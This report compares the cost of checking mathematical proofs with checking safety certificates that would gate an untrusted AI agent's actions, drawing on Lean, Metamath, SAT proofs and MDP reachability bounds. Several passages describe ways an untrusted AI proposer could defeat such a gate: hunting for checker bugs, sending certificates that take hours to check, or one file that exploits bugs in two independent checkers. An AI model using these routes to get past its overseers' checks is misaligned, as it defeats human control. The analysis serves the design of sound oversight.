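# The cost of checking safety certificates for actions compared with checking mathematical proofs

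## What a checker has to decide, in mathematics and before an action

A certificate is data that lets someone check a claim without repeating the search that produced the data. For example, two factors of a very large number certify that the number is not prime. Finding them may take months of computing, but multiplying them together takes a moment. Theorem provers, the programs in which mathematicians and engineers write machine-checked proofs, separate searching from checking in the same way. A proposer, which may be a person, a search program or a language model, looks for a proof by any method. A checker, usually a much smaller program, then accepts or rejects the result. If the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts no false claim, the proposer's mistakes can waste time but cannot turn a false statement into a theorem.

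Some AI safety researchers would like to check an AI agent's actions in the same way. An untrusted program suggests an action, and a small trusted checker decides whether the agent may carry it out. Checking a fully written-out proof usually takes little computation and gives an exact answer. The same may or may not be true of checking that an action is safe, depending on the exact claim about the action, the description of the environment, and the kind of certificate that comes with the claim.

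### Kernels and independent checkers

One standard way to build a checker goes back to LCF, a theorem prover that Robin Milner began at Stanford in 1972 and developed further at Edinburgh. In the Edinburgh version, a theorem is a special type of data, and the programming language allows code to create a value of that type only through a short list of functions, called the kernel, with one function for each axiom or rule of inference. One such function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Users can add thousands of lines of proof-search code, but that code can produce theorems only through the kernel. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) summarizes the design as an untrusted frontend that produces evidence and a small trusted checker that validates it. Kernels can be very small. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* puts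 that prover's kernel at about 400 lines of mostly functional OCaml code. An LCF-style prover also doesn't need to store proofs. It performs each inference once and keeps the theorem in memory, but not the derivation.

The de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician behind the early proof language Automath, requires a prover to keep its derivations as written proofs that a small independent program can recheck. A sceptic can then write their own checker and ignore the prover. Metamath, a deliberately simple proof language, has 17 known verifiers in almost as many programming languages, according to Carneiro (2020), in *Metamath Zero*. Carneiro's own system runs the checker in a separate process, because in a language such as C++ a memory error anywhere in a program can corrupt a kernel in the same program. He also splits the checker's input into two files. A readable specification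 file, which people have to trust, holds the axioms, the definitions and the statement of the theorem. The proof file does not need to be readable. Without this split, a successful check would show the user that something was correct without showing what it was.

### The same pattern in self-modifying agents

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley carried the pattern over from theorems to actions. Their concern was an AI system that can rewrite itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, modelled agents whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents, goals included. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, then set out what they call the suggester-verifier architecture. The agent makes an observation *o* and has a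 default action ready, π_fb(*o*), which comes from a fallback policy that may be as tame as "do nothing". An intelligent but not fully trusted suggester returns either an error or an action *a* together with a formal proof, in a theory such as the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), of the sentence

EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, π_fb(*o*)),

where EU is expected utility. If the proof checks, the agent takes action *a*. If the suggester fails or the proof is faulty, the agent falls back on the default.

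So the proof was meant to show that the proposed action would do at least as well in expectation as the default. If the action was to rewrite the agent, the proof also had to cover whatever the rewritten agent would do. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, illustrates the difficulty with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers decided to run it without knowing what moves it would make against Kasparov, relying on a more abstract belief about how it searched for good ones. Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, call for such abstract reasoning to stay reliable even when the future versions are far more intelligent than the system that approves them.

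Most of this work addressed a logical obstacle. An agent that reasons in a theory T and wants a successor with the same verifier needs the premise that whatever T proves is true, and by theorems of Gödel and Löb no consistent theory of the relevant strength can prove that about itself. One workaround is to give each successor a slightly weaker theory, but an agent that starts seven levels up can then justify only seven rewrites. The obstacle concerns which proofs exist. The 2014 model ignores how long a proof is and how much work it takes to check, although EU contains essentially the agent's whole picture of its environment. The model requires only a definition of EU in the language of set theory. Nobody has to compute its value, so the proof must contain every step from the definition to the inequality.

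Later versions of the idea use real provers. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, consider an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with an updated version. In the simplest arrangement, an update must come with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement, and a syntactic check confirms that it either leaves the replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, unchanged or removes it. The designers then have to show only once that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true. If updates may also change the replacement mechanism, the step from "provable" to "true" has to work again for each new version, and Fallenstein and Kumar ensure this only by assuming stronger axioms about infinite sets. In Amin's 2026 paper, a language model or any other proposer suggests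 changes to a running interpreter. Each change needs a proof, checked by the kernel of the prover Lean, that existing programs keep their meaning. One change that passes gives meaning to an expression that had none, so that applying the number 2 to 3 and 4 now yields 24, while 1 plus 2 is still 3. A change that would double every numerical result fails because no proof of the required kind exists.

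An interpreter is a mathematical object, and the same program does the same thing each time it runs. When an agent acts in a kitchen or a power station, the results depend partly on chance.

### Two claims

The claims that a checker might face in the two settings look like this:

- This derivation proves this theorem.
- In model *M*, from state *s*, under policy π, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most δ.

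The second requires some definitions. A world model is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The most common kind of world model below is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. A reachability bound is a claim of the form shown in the second line above.

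One example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a room with an unguarded staircase. Time runs in minutes, and the model has four states, two of which, docked and fallen, are final.

| State | Action | Next state and its probability |
|---|---|---|
| In the room | Clean | In the room 0.7, at the edge 0.1, docked 0.2 |
| In the room | Go home | Docked 1 |
| At the edge | Back off | In the room 0.98, fallen 0.02 |
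| At the edge | Sweep along the edge | In the room 0.9, fallen 0.1 |

Suppose the policy is to clean when in the room and to back off when at the edge. Let *x* be the probability of ever falling when the robot starts in the room, and *y* the same probability when it starts at the edge. Then *x* = 0.7*x* + 0.1*y* and *y* = 0.98*x* + 0.02, which gives *x* = 1/101 and *y* = 3/101. The claim "from the room, the probability of ever falling is at most 1/100" is therefore just barely true. Changing one entry of the policy, so that the robot sweeps along the edge instead of backing off, raises the probability from the room to 1/21, nearly five per cent, and makes the claim false. The first action is "clean" in both cases, so to decide whether to allow it, a checker needs either the rest of the policy or an assumption about what the robot will do afterwards.

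No proof about the model can establish whether the numbers in the table describe a real staircase. From here on, this report takes the model as given.

Once the model is fixed, the reachability bound is a mathematical statement. The transition probabilities are fractions, and solving two linear equations gives a probability of falling of 1/101, which is less than 1/100. With a library of formal probability theory, someone could prove the bound in HOL Light or Lean and have the kernel check every step. Every true bound of this kind has a proof if the model has finitely many states, fractional probabilities and a policy of the kind just defined. The difference between theorem provers and safety checkers is therefore in the kind of claim they check and the kind of certificate that people find practical for it.

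The two claims also differ in what the checker receives. "This derivation proves this theorem" already includes its certificate, the derivation, so the checker only has to read it. The reachability bound is stated without a certificate, which makes it comparable to a theorem without its derivation, and nobody thinks that is easy to check. For a fair comparison, we have to supply the bound with a certificate too, and then ask how big the certificate is and what it takes to read it.

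A safety certificate can be checked by a fast special-purpose program, so it need not be a derivation in the prover's own logic. One can write a program that tests certificates for reachability bounds, prove once in a theorem prover that whatever it accepts is true, and from then on just run the program. Logicians call this computational reflection. Fallenstein and Kumar cite a survey by John Harrison, who found no evidence that reflection had ever made an otherwise infeasible proof technique feasible, though he acknowledged that the speed-up can be significant.

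### Four measures of cost

Certificate size is one of four quantities we can use to compare such different checks. It matters because someone has to produce, store and send the certificate. For a reachability bound, the certificate may be a handful of fractions or a number for each of a billion states. An LCF-style prover that discards its derivations produces no certificate, so anyone who wants to recheck the theorem has to rerun the whole development.

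Checking time affects an agent most directly, because the agent has to wait. Assessing it requires knowing both how fast the time grows with the model and the certificate, and how many seconds the check takes on an actual machine. Carneiro, whose checker verifies Metamath's main library in under 200 milliseconds, remarks that large differences in speed change how a check can be used, since a process that takes hours belongs in a nightly run and one that takes milliseconds can run between keystrokes. For an agent, the corresponding distinction is between checks that can finish before its next action and checks that somebody must complete before it starts work.

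Exactness is whether acceptance settles the claim or leaves a stated chance of error. A kernel's acceptance settles it if the kernel works. Other gates have an error rate by design. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an architecture in which each self-modification must pass a gate whose certificates count against a fixed error budget. This kind of error is different from the δ in a reachability bound, which is part of the claim being checked. For example, a kernel can establish with certainty that the robot falls with probability at most 1/100, while a statistical test can leave a 1 per cent doubt about whether a perfectly safe robot is safe.

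The last measure is the trusted base, which is everything that has to be correct for an accepted claim to be true. For HOL Light, this includes the 400 lines, the OCaml compiler, the operating system and the processor. Carneiro separates faults in the logic, which mathematicians have studied closely, from faults in the implementation, where the usual argument for correctness is that the software has worked well enough so far. Checking a reachability bound may also require trusting a numerical solver and its rounding. Carneiro's point about the specification file applies even more strongly to an agent, because the file holds the world model, the policy, the set of bad states and δ, whereas in mathematics it may hold a few definitions and a one-line theorem. A person who misreads any part of the agent's specification will trust a theorem that is true but doesn't prove what they think it does.

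The measures trade off against one another. Writing out every step makes the certificate larger, but it shrinks the trusted base because a simpler program can then do the checking.

### Short certificates, and claims about every future

In complexity theory, a class of yes-or-no questions is in NP if every instance whose answer is yes has a certificate of at most polynomial length in the size of the instance, and some program can check certificates in polynomial time without ever accepting one for an instance whose answer is no. "Does this number have a factor other than itself and 1?" is in NP, and the factor is the certificate. "Can this sudoku be completed?" is also in NP, for grids of any size. The definition doesn't require certificates to be easy to find, or require a certificate when the answer is no. A completed grid shows that a sudoku has a solution, but there is no equally obvious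 way to show that a sudoku has none.

Mathematical proof fits this definition only if the proof's length is bounded. Whether a theorem has a derivation of at most *n* symbols is a question in NP, provided *n* counts towards the size of the question. Whether it has a derivation of any length is not in NP. In a theory such as ZFC, no computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof. If one did, a program could decide whether any sentence is provable by trying all derivations up to the limit, and logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can do that. Checking a proof therefore takes little computation relative to the proof's length, but the proof may be extremely long relative to the theorem. This is seldom a problem for mathematicians, because a kernel receives only proofs that somebody has managed to produce. An agent has less choice about what to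 prove, because the situation determines which actions need a certificate. Some safe and useful actions may have no certificate short enough to write down, and the agent must then use its fallback.

Some true claims about all futures probably have no short certificate. Suppose that forty coin flips decide how an episode goes, and that a short program reads the results and determines whether the outcome is bad. One sequence of flips that leads to a bad outcome is enough to show that a bad outcome is possible, but showing that none is possible requires ruling out a bad outcome for all 2^40 sequences, about 1.1 trillion. Often a short argument covers them all together. But if every true claim of this sort had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP, the class of questions in which the answer no has short certificates. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal, though nobody has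 proved that they differ. A reachability bound with δ above zero is harder still to check, because the checker has to verify a limit on the total probability of the bad sequences, not only whether any exist.

The vacuum cleaner example avoids these problems. The robot has infinitely many possible futures, since it can move between room and edge for any number of minutes, but checking the two fractions 1/101 and 3/101 takes only two lines of arithmetic. This works because the model is explicit, meaning that it lists every state and every transition, and a certificate with one number per state is short compared with that list. If the same robot worked in a building with thirty doors, each of which could be open or shut, a page of rules could still describe the model, but the doors alone would have 2^30 configurations, a little over a billion. A certificate with one number per state would then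 be far longer than the model's description.

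## How a proof kernel checks a proof, and how long it takes

Theorem provers already handle files comparable in size to a certificate with a billion numbers. Lean's main mathematical library, for example, fills several gigabytes when written out in full for an outside checker. So there are measurements of how long checking takes, and they help separate the time due to a proof's length from the time the kernel spends on work the proof leaves for it to do.

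### A five-line proof

Carneiro illustrates Metamath Zero with a small system of logic that includes these rules, in which the Greek letters stand for any formula:

- K: φ → (ψ → φ)
- S: (φ → (ψ → χ)) → ((φ → ψ) → (φ → χ))
- Modus ponens: from φ → ψ and φ, infer ψ

The system has no rule that a statement implies itself, but five lines are enough to derive it.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
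| 1 | (p → ((p → p) → p)) → ((p → (p → p)) → (p → p)) | S |
| 2 | p → ((p → p) → p) | K |
| 3 | (p → (p → p)) → (p → p) | Modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | p → (p → p) | K |
| 5 | p → p | Modus ponens, lines 3 and 4 |

Suppose a kernel has accepted the first two lines and reaches line 3. It looks up modus ponens in its table of rules and substitutes line 2 for φ and line 3 for ψ. It then compares the resulting premises with lines 1 and 2. They match, so it stores line 3 as a proved formula that later lines may use. A misplaced bracket in line 2 would make the comparison fail, and the kernel would reject the proof. Once the kernel has accepted line 5, it can add p → p to its table, and later proofs can use it in one step.

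Metamath Zero's proof file supplies the substitutions and the formula that each step is supposed to prove. The checker only has to confirm them, rather than work out the substitutions by matching the rule against the earlier lines. Carneiro's motto for this is "don't search, know the answer". His second motto is "don't repeat yourself". The formula p → p occurs eight times in the table above, but a Metamath Zero proof can build it once, save it under a number, and refer to that number afterwards. The checker requires the proof to build only one copy of each formula to be compared, so it can test whether two formulas are equal by checking whether they have the same memory address. This takes the same time however long the formulas are.

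### Nearly linear time

If each step takes about the same time, checking time is proportional to the number of steps. Carneiro claims only that this is nearly true, because the checker has to go through a theorem's whole statement to apply it. A proof of length *n* that uses statements of length up to *m* can therefore take time proportional to *mn*. His example of a slow case is a theorem whose statement contains a large number written in unary, as a long row of successor symbols. If the number is a million and a proof applies the theorem a million times, the file holds a few million symbols but the checker makes about a trillion comparisons. Carneiro calls such cases contrived, since one statement has to be about as long as the entire proof.

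In *Lessons from Metamath*, a later exchange with other Metamath users, Carneiro (2022) discusses two more qualifications. The first is that linear time assumes the checker can fetch any theorem from its table equally fast, regardless of the table's size. With some data structures, look-ups take longer as the table grows, which adds a logarithmic factor. He counted about three million look-ups in set.mm, the main Metamath library, and found that proofs mostly return to theorems they used recently or to close neighbours of those. He also guesses that in most Metamath checkers substitution takes 20 to 100 times as long as loading the theorem, so look-ups are a small part of the total time. The second qualification concerns the original Metamath, which stores formulas as strings of symbols. A step that joins a formula to itself doubles its length, so forty such steps give a string about a trillion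 times as long. Metamath Zero avoids this by sharing the repeated part.

In a 2019 measurement, Carneiro's checker verified the whole set.mm library in 195 milliseconds on one thread of a 3.9 GHz processor, using less than a megabyte of working memory. The library then had 34 MB of text and over 23,000 proofs, so each proof took eight or nine microseconds on average. Two other checkers had taken 0.7 seconds and about 8 seconds on the same library, though the 0.7-second run used a slower machine. The 195-millisecond figure is out of date, since set.mm had grown to 42,879 theorems by Carneiro's count in May 2022. It also excludes the time needed to check definitions, because his translation from Metamath kept them as axioms and the checker did not examine them.

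Producing the proof file takes much longer than checking it. Carneiro wrote about a thousand theorems of basic arithmetic in a more convenient language. An untrusted compiler took about 5.5 seconds to turn them into a Metamath Zero proof, and the checker then took 2 milliseconds to check it. He had not optimized the compiler as heavily as the checker, but the compiler also has to fill in the proof's details so that the trusted checker doesn't have to.

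### Lean's libraries, timed

Metamath Zero was designed for fast checking. Lean, which far more people use, was designed mainly for writing mathematics and software, so it is a harder test of the claim that checking time grows in proportion to the proof's size. *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026) introduced a public benchmark for Lean checkers in January 2026. The benchmark had five checkers by late February. Nine months later it had 36, written in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. Each checker reads the same exported proofs in a text format that gives every node of every expression its own entry.

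The Lean Kernel Arena results of 28 November 2026 cover four general libraries: init and std, which come with Lean; cslib, a computer science library; and Mathlib, the main mathematical library. The table compares Lean's official checker with the fastest one, nano-lean. The rates come from simple division. Nano-lean's figures for the smaller libraries are approximate because the arena gives its times on them only as rounded ratios.

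| Library | Size | Official checker | MB per second | nano-lean | MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| init | 331.7 MB | 66.9 s | 5.0 | 3.9 s | 84 |
| std | 557.2 MB | 1.85 min | 5.0 | 6.2 s | 90 |
| cslib | 2.3 GB | 9.43 min | 4.1 | 23 s | 102 |
| Mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 min | 2.9 | 63.0 s | 94 |

The arena calculates these times by counting the instructions a checker executes and dividing by a fixed rate of 6 billion per second, so that results from different machines are comparable. Spreading the work over many processor cores does not reduce a checker's reported time.

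Mathlib is about 18 times the size of init. The official checker takes 30 times as long to check Mathlib as init, while nano-lean takes about 16 times as long. Both check the same proofs, so the official checker's slowdown probably comes from how it is written rather than from anything larger libraries inherently require. Four libraries aren't enough to confirm this, because they differ in content as well as size. In other files, checking time is even less closely related to size. The official checker processes cedar at 5.9 MB per second, navier-stokes-euler at 2.2 and reachability at 0.8.

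Even when checking time is close to proportional to proof size, the constant differs between checkers. The Mathlib test file has 112.1 million lines, according to its page on the Lean Kernel Arena. At the arena's conversion rate, the official checker executes about 108,000 instructions per line and nano-lean about 3,400. In January, a user asked why an independent checker named nanoda was almost twice as fast as the official one. Chris Bailey, nanoda's author, replied in Breitner's discussion thread that nanoda has only one job, so it can use sparser data structures. The official checker's figure for Mathlib would therefore be a poor basis for predicting how much computation a specialized safety checker might need.

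### When the kernel has to compute

One of the arena's performance tests is a 110.6 KB file called proj-applied-struct. The official checker takes 14.0 seconds to check it, although at the rate it achieves on Mathlib it should take about 0.04 seconds. nano-lean takes a little over a millisecond, less than 1/11,000 of the official checker's time. In such cases, the size of a Lean proof is a poor guide to its checking time.

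Besides comparing formulas, Lean's kernel has to decide whether two different expressions compute to the same value. In Lean, a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 can be the single word "rfl", short for reflexivity, the principle that everything equals itself. To accept it, the kernel evaluates 2 + 2 and gets 4. Two expressions are definitionally equal if unfolding definitions, running functions and applying a few other rules makes them the same. One of those rules, proof irrelevance, treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal. A single proof can require many such comparisons, and the file doesn't specify how to carry them out.

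Two small tests in the Lean Kernel Arena, both taken from a 2026 paper by Courant and Leroy, show the difficulty. They use a function called count, which takes on the order of *k*² steps to evaluate at the number *k*. In *perf/args-before-unfold*, the kernel has to compare count(1000) with count(999 + 1). If it compares the arguments first, it needs about a thousand steps to find that 999 + 1 is 1000, and it never has to run count. If it evaluates both sides first, it needs about a million steps. In *perf/discarded-argument*, evaluating first is faster. The test wraps count(200) and count(201) in a function that ignores its argument and always returns zero, so running the outer function first leaves zero on both sides. A kernel that compares the arguments first does two long calculations, finds that the results differ, and then has to discard that answer.

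No fixed order is right for both tests, so a kernel needs a heuristic for which comparison to try first. This is a form of search, which Carneiro's file format was meant to remove from the checker. A bad choice can make checking much slower. The Lean Kernel Arena's test *perf/irrelevance-before-evaluation* compares two proofs of the same statement, which a kernel can accept as equal at once by proof irrelevance. Nano-lean checks this 17.5 KB file in 0.63 milliseconds, and a checker written in TeX takes 51.8 seconds.

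Checking time also depends on whether the checker keeps a record of the parts it has already examined. In the Lean Kernel Arena's test *perf/app-lam*, each level of a nested expression contains two copies of the level below, which the file stores only once. A checker with such a record examines each level once. Without it, the work doubles at every level, so the time grows exponentially with the depth while the file grows only modestly. Even with the record, some ways of handling variables lead to quadratic time.

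Users who want the kernel to do a long computation can write a proof by reflection, in which the kernel runs a program already proved correct, such as the certificate-testing program described earlier. If a theorem depends on a million cases, the user only has to state in the proof that the program returns "true" for them, and the kernel confirms this by running the program. The proof file is shorter because the kernel reruns the calculation instead of reading a record of it.

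Ho (2024), in *Time spent on checking proof terms*, asked why the prover Coq, since renamed Rocq, pauses at the end of a proof to check it while Lean does not. Carneiro answered that Lean, unlike Coq, does little computation at that point. Lean's kernel does recheck the proof, but this is usually not what makes the user wait.

No technique can make such comparisons quick in every case. In *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), Carneiro proved that definitional equality under Lean's full rules is undecidable, meaning that no program answers correctly for every pair of expressions. He constructs an expression that simulates an arbitrary computer program. Given a hypothesis that the program halts, Lean's rules allow the expression to unfold one step for each step of the program, even if the hypothesis is false. Whether the expression equals a certain value then depends on whether the program halts.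 A procedure that decided all such equalities would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

Lean's kernel recognizes only some of the equalities that the rules permit. The arena has seven tests whose names refer to transitivity (if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C). In one group of three, the official checker accepts that A equals B and that B equals C, but rejects that A equals C. The arena accepts either answer, because rejecting a true equality is inconvenient but doesn't let a false theorem through. In practice, the user adds an intermediate step.

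True equalities can still have certificates despite this result. Each equality that follows from the rules does so by a finite chain of unfoldings, which the proof file could list. Metamath Zero takes this approach, with explicit instructions for unfolding a definition. Carneiro argues that a sufficiently expressive logic can simulate any computation with a constant factor of overhead, so a calculation of a billion steps needs a proof of some billions of symbols. A designer can have the checker redo the calculation, or store a record of it for the checker to read.

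If the checker has to compute, the size of a certificate is not enough to predict how long an agent must wait before acting. An untrusted proposer could, by accident or on purpose, send a tiny certificate that takes hours to check. The arena gives every test a time limit, 40 seconds for many small files and 68.7 minutes for Mathlib. An agent's checker would also need a limit, and the agent would take the fallback action if the check ran over. This keeps the check sound, but the agent will sometimes give up a safe action because its certificate was slow to check.

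### Short claims with enormous proofs

A fast checker is of limited help if the proof itself is enormous. Proof complexity is the study of how long proofs have to be. *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (1979), by Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow, gave the field its basic definition. A proof system for propositional logic is in effect any checker that runs in polynomial time, accepts some proof of each formula that is true under all assignments, and accepts no proof of any other formula. The paper shows that a system with polynomially long proofs for all these formulas exists if and only if NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The definition includes even extremely clever checkers, so a better proof language would not avoid the problem.

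For particular systems, we don't need to rely on an unproved conjecture. By the pigeonhole principle, eleven pigeons cannot occupy ten holes without sharing. A formula can express the opposite claim with 110 yes-or-no variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 561 clauses. Each clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold, such as "pigeon 3 is not in hole 7, or pigeon 5 is not in hole 7". Refuting the formula means deriving a contradiction from its clauses. The system called resolution has only one rule, which takes two clauses, one containing *x* and the other containing not-*x*, and combines their remaining alternatives into a new clause. Armin Haken proved in *The Intractability of Resolution* (1985) that the length of the shortest resolution refutation grows exponentially with the number of holes.

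People find the pigeonhole principle obvious because they count, but counting is awkward to express in resolution. Cook had already shown that refutations of polynomial length exist if a proof may also introduce new variables as abbreviations. The exponential length therefore depended on the proof language as well as the theorem. Designers of certificates for safe actions face the same choice of language. A richer language may make an impossibly long certificate manageable, but it also requires a more complicated checker.

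In other cases nobody has found a short proof in any language. For example, *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that we can colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 with two colours so that no three numbers of one colour satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*², but that we can't do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. A colouring is enough to prove the first claim, and at one bit per number it fits into less than a kilobyte. The proof of the second claim took almost 200 terabytes. Just reading a file of that size at 94 MB per second, nano-lean's rate on Mathlib, would take nearly 25 days, so even a checker whose running time grows only linearly with the length of the proof can be too slow for an agent that needs an answer immediately.

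A computer search produced the 200-terabyte proof, and a mathematician may still find one that is only two pages long. Heule, Kullmann and Marek also released a compressed 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can reconstruct the full proof. Using the certificate requires much less storage but much more recomputation.

### Hints in SAT proofs

The program that solved the Pythagorean triples problem was a SAT solver, which searches for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of clauses. When no such values exist, modern solvers produce a proof by listing the new clauses they derived during the search, ending with a clause that has no alternatives left and so can't be true. The triples proof used the common format DRAT, which lists the new clauses without identifying the earlier clauses each one follows from, so the checker has to find them. With millions of clauses in memory,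 this can take about as long as the solver's original search.

Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues addressed this in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2017) with a format called LRAT, which adds hints. The following four clauses can't all hold:

1. *a* or *b*
2. not-*a* or *b*
3. *a* or not-*b*
4. not-*a* or not-*b*

An LRAT file might add clause 5, "*b*", with the hint "1, 2". The checker assumes that *b* is false. Clause 1 then forces *a* to be true, which makes clause 2 false. This contradiction proves clause 5. The file then adds the empty clause with the hint "5, 3, 4". Clause 5 makes *b* true, clause 3 then makes *a* true, and clause 4 is therefore false, which completes the refutation. At each step the checker reads only the clauses in the hint, in the order given. Without the hints, it would have to search all its clauses for ones that force a variable.

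With hints, checking steps like these takes time close to linear in the length of the file. (LRAT also permits a more complicated kind of step, for new clauses that don't follow from the old ones but can't make a satisfiable list unsatisfiable.) The hints can come from an untrusted program, because a wrong hint makes the step fail and the checker reject the proof, and can't make a false refutation pass. The checker can also be much simpler, because it follows the hints instead of searching and so doesn't need the elaborate data structures that fast search requires. This simplicity let Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues produce LRAT checkers and prove them correct in theorem provers.

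### Bugs in the kernel

All of this assumes that the checker works. Kernels are small and experts read them closely, but they do have bugs, some of which let through proofs of "False", a statement that implies every other statement. Lean fixed two within a week in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found the earlier flaw with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the release notes for version 4.32.1 by Lean (2026), a malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have had more direct ways to cheat. The flaw did not affect comparator, the tool the notes recommend for checking proofs whose authors may be dishonest. This supports Carneiro's decision to run the checker in its own process.

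The other bug was worse. Ramana Kumar discovered that the kernel skipped part of its type checking for a certain kind of nested data type. According to the notes for version 4.32.2 by Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit this even through comparator. Kumar used the bug to make the kernel accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which nobody has proved or disproved, is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if one repeatedly halves even numbers and replaces each odd number with three times itself plus one.

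Running an independent checker is supposed to catch this sort of failure. A June 2026 presentation by Lean (2026) argues that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, according to the discussion *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*. That version had a different bug, a missing check on a type name, which its maintainer had only just fixed. Kumar's proof passed both checkers because it put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted in the place that the official kernel never inspected.

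Two unrelated checkers can miss the same error if the person writing the proof knows a bug in each and finds one file that triggers both, though they would rarely do so if bugs struck at random. Mathematicians seldom face such an opponent, but a gate for an untrusted AI system exists because the proposer might be one. A capable proposer can also look for flaws in the checker instead of safe actions, and Hulin's discovery is evidence that language models can already help with that. The check remains useful, but a record of working well on honest proofs is weak evidence of how well it will work on dishonest ones.

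Other provers have had similar faults. A bug report published by Red Hat (2026) in August describes a fault in Rocq's test that recursive functions terminate. The test examined a function's calls to itself but not calls between functions defined together, so Rocq accepted a definition that never terminates, which can be used to prove that a number equals its own successor. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a comment on the Collatz affair, mentions soundness bugs in the prover Isabelle and many others. Independent checkers have faults too. The Lean Kernel Arena's test *nat-rec-rules* preserves a false proof that nanoda once accepted. A checker should construct the rules for a data type itself and compare them with those in the file. If it compares the file's rules with themselves, they will always match, and it will miss any errors in them.

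The arena now tests for errors like these with 97 invalid proofs. In the November results, nine of the 36 checkers accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six. A checker's speed doesn't indicate its reliability. For example, rpylean checks Mathlib in 96.3 seconds, faster than all but four others, but accepts four of the invalid proofs. Nano-lean is even faster and rejects all 97, which is encouraging, though the tests cover only mistakes that somebody has already thought of.

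One could instead prove that the checker is correct. *Lean4Lean* describes a checker by Carneiro, written in Lean itself, that can handle all of Mathlib. Parts of the checker have been proved to follow an abstract description of Lean's rules, and work on those proofs uncovered a soundness bug. But according to the Lean Kernel Arena's page on *lean4lean*, the checker's code derives directly from the official kernel, so the two probably share some bugs and don't count as independent. A proof of correctness also needs an exact statement of what the checker should accept, and Breitner noted that people writing checkers had little to go on besides the official kernel's behaviour, including its quirks.

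Proving a checker correct can also make proofs longer. Carneiro discusses Milawa, a prover that began with a checker simple enough to inspect by hand. That checker verifies a stronger one, which verifies a still stronger one, and so on for about a dozen levels. Translating a proof down one level multiplies its length by a constant, so its length grows exponentially with the number of levels, and a proof translated to the bottom level is too long for the simple checker to check in practice. Carneiro attributes this growth to the limited expressiveness of the lower levels rather than to the layered approach itself. His own checker uses a logic strong enough to simulate computations without that growth, and he intended to prove the checker correct down to its machine code.

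## Checking a probability bound on a model whose states can be listed

To check a reachability bound on an explicit model, a program only has to multiply, add and compare numbers. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, describe certificates that make this possible for every MDP with finitely many states. The certificate gives a number *x*(*s*) between 0 and 1 for each state *s*, and the checker tests two conditions:

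- *x*(*s*) = 1 for every bad state *s*.
- For every other state *s* and every action *a* available there, the expected value of *x* in the next state is at most *x*(*s*).

If *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s*′, the second condition is

Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *x*(*s*′) ≤ *x*(*s*),

where the sum covers all next states *s*′. When both conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching a bad state from *s* is at most *x*(*s*), whatever policy the agent follows.

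For example, suppose that in each minute a machine in state *s* breaks with probability 0.01, finishes its job safely with probability 0.49, and otherwise stays in *s*. The broken state is bad, so *x* is 1 there, and *x* can be 0 once the job is finished. The probability *p* of ever breaking satisfies *p* = 0.01 + 0.5*p*, so it is 0.02. A certificate with *x*(*s*) = 0.03 passes, because the expected value of *x* one minute later is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.025, which is at most 0.03. A certificate with *x*(*s*) = 0.015 fails, because the expected value is 0.0175, which is more than 0.015. In both cases, the checker tests the certificate without solving the equation for *p*.

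### Why the inequality proves the bound

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Let *p*ₙ(*s*) be the highest probability, under any policy, of reaching a bad state from *s* within *n* steps. Then *p*₀ is 1 in bad states and 0 everywhere else, so it is at most *x*. Now suppose that *p*ₙ is at most *x* in every state. An agent in *s* with *n* + 1 steps left takes some action *a* and then has *n* steps left, so its probability of reaching a bad state is at most Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *p*ₙ(*s*′). Since *p*ₙ is at most *x*, this sum is at most Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *x*(*s*′), which is at most *x*(*s*) by the certificate's conditions. So the bound holds for every number of steps. Any run that reaches a bad state does so after finitely many steps, so the bound also holds for the probability of ever reaching one.

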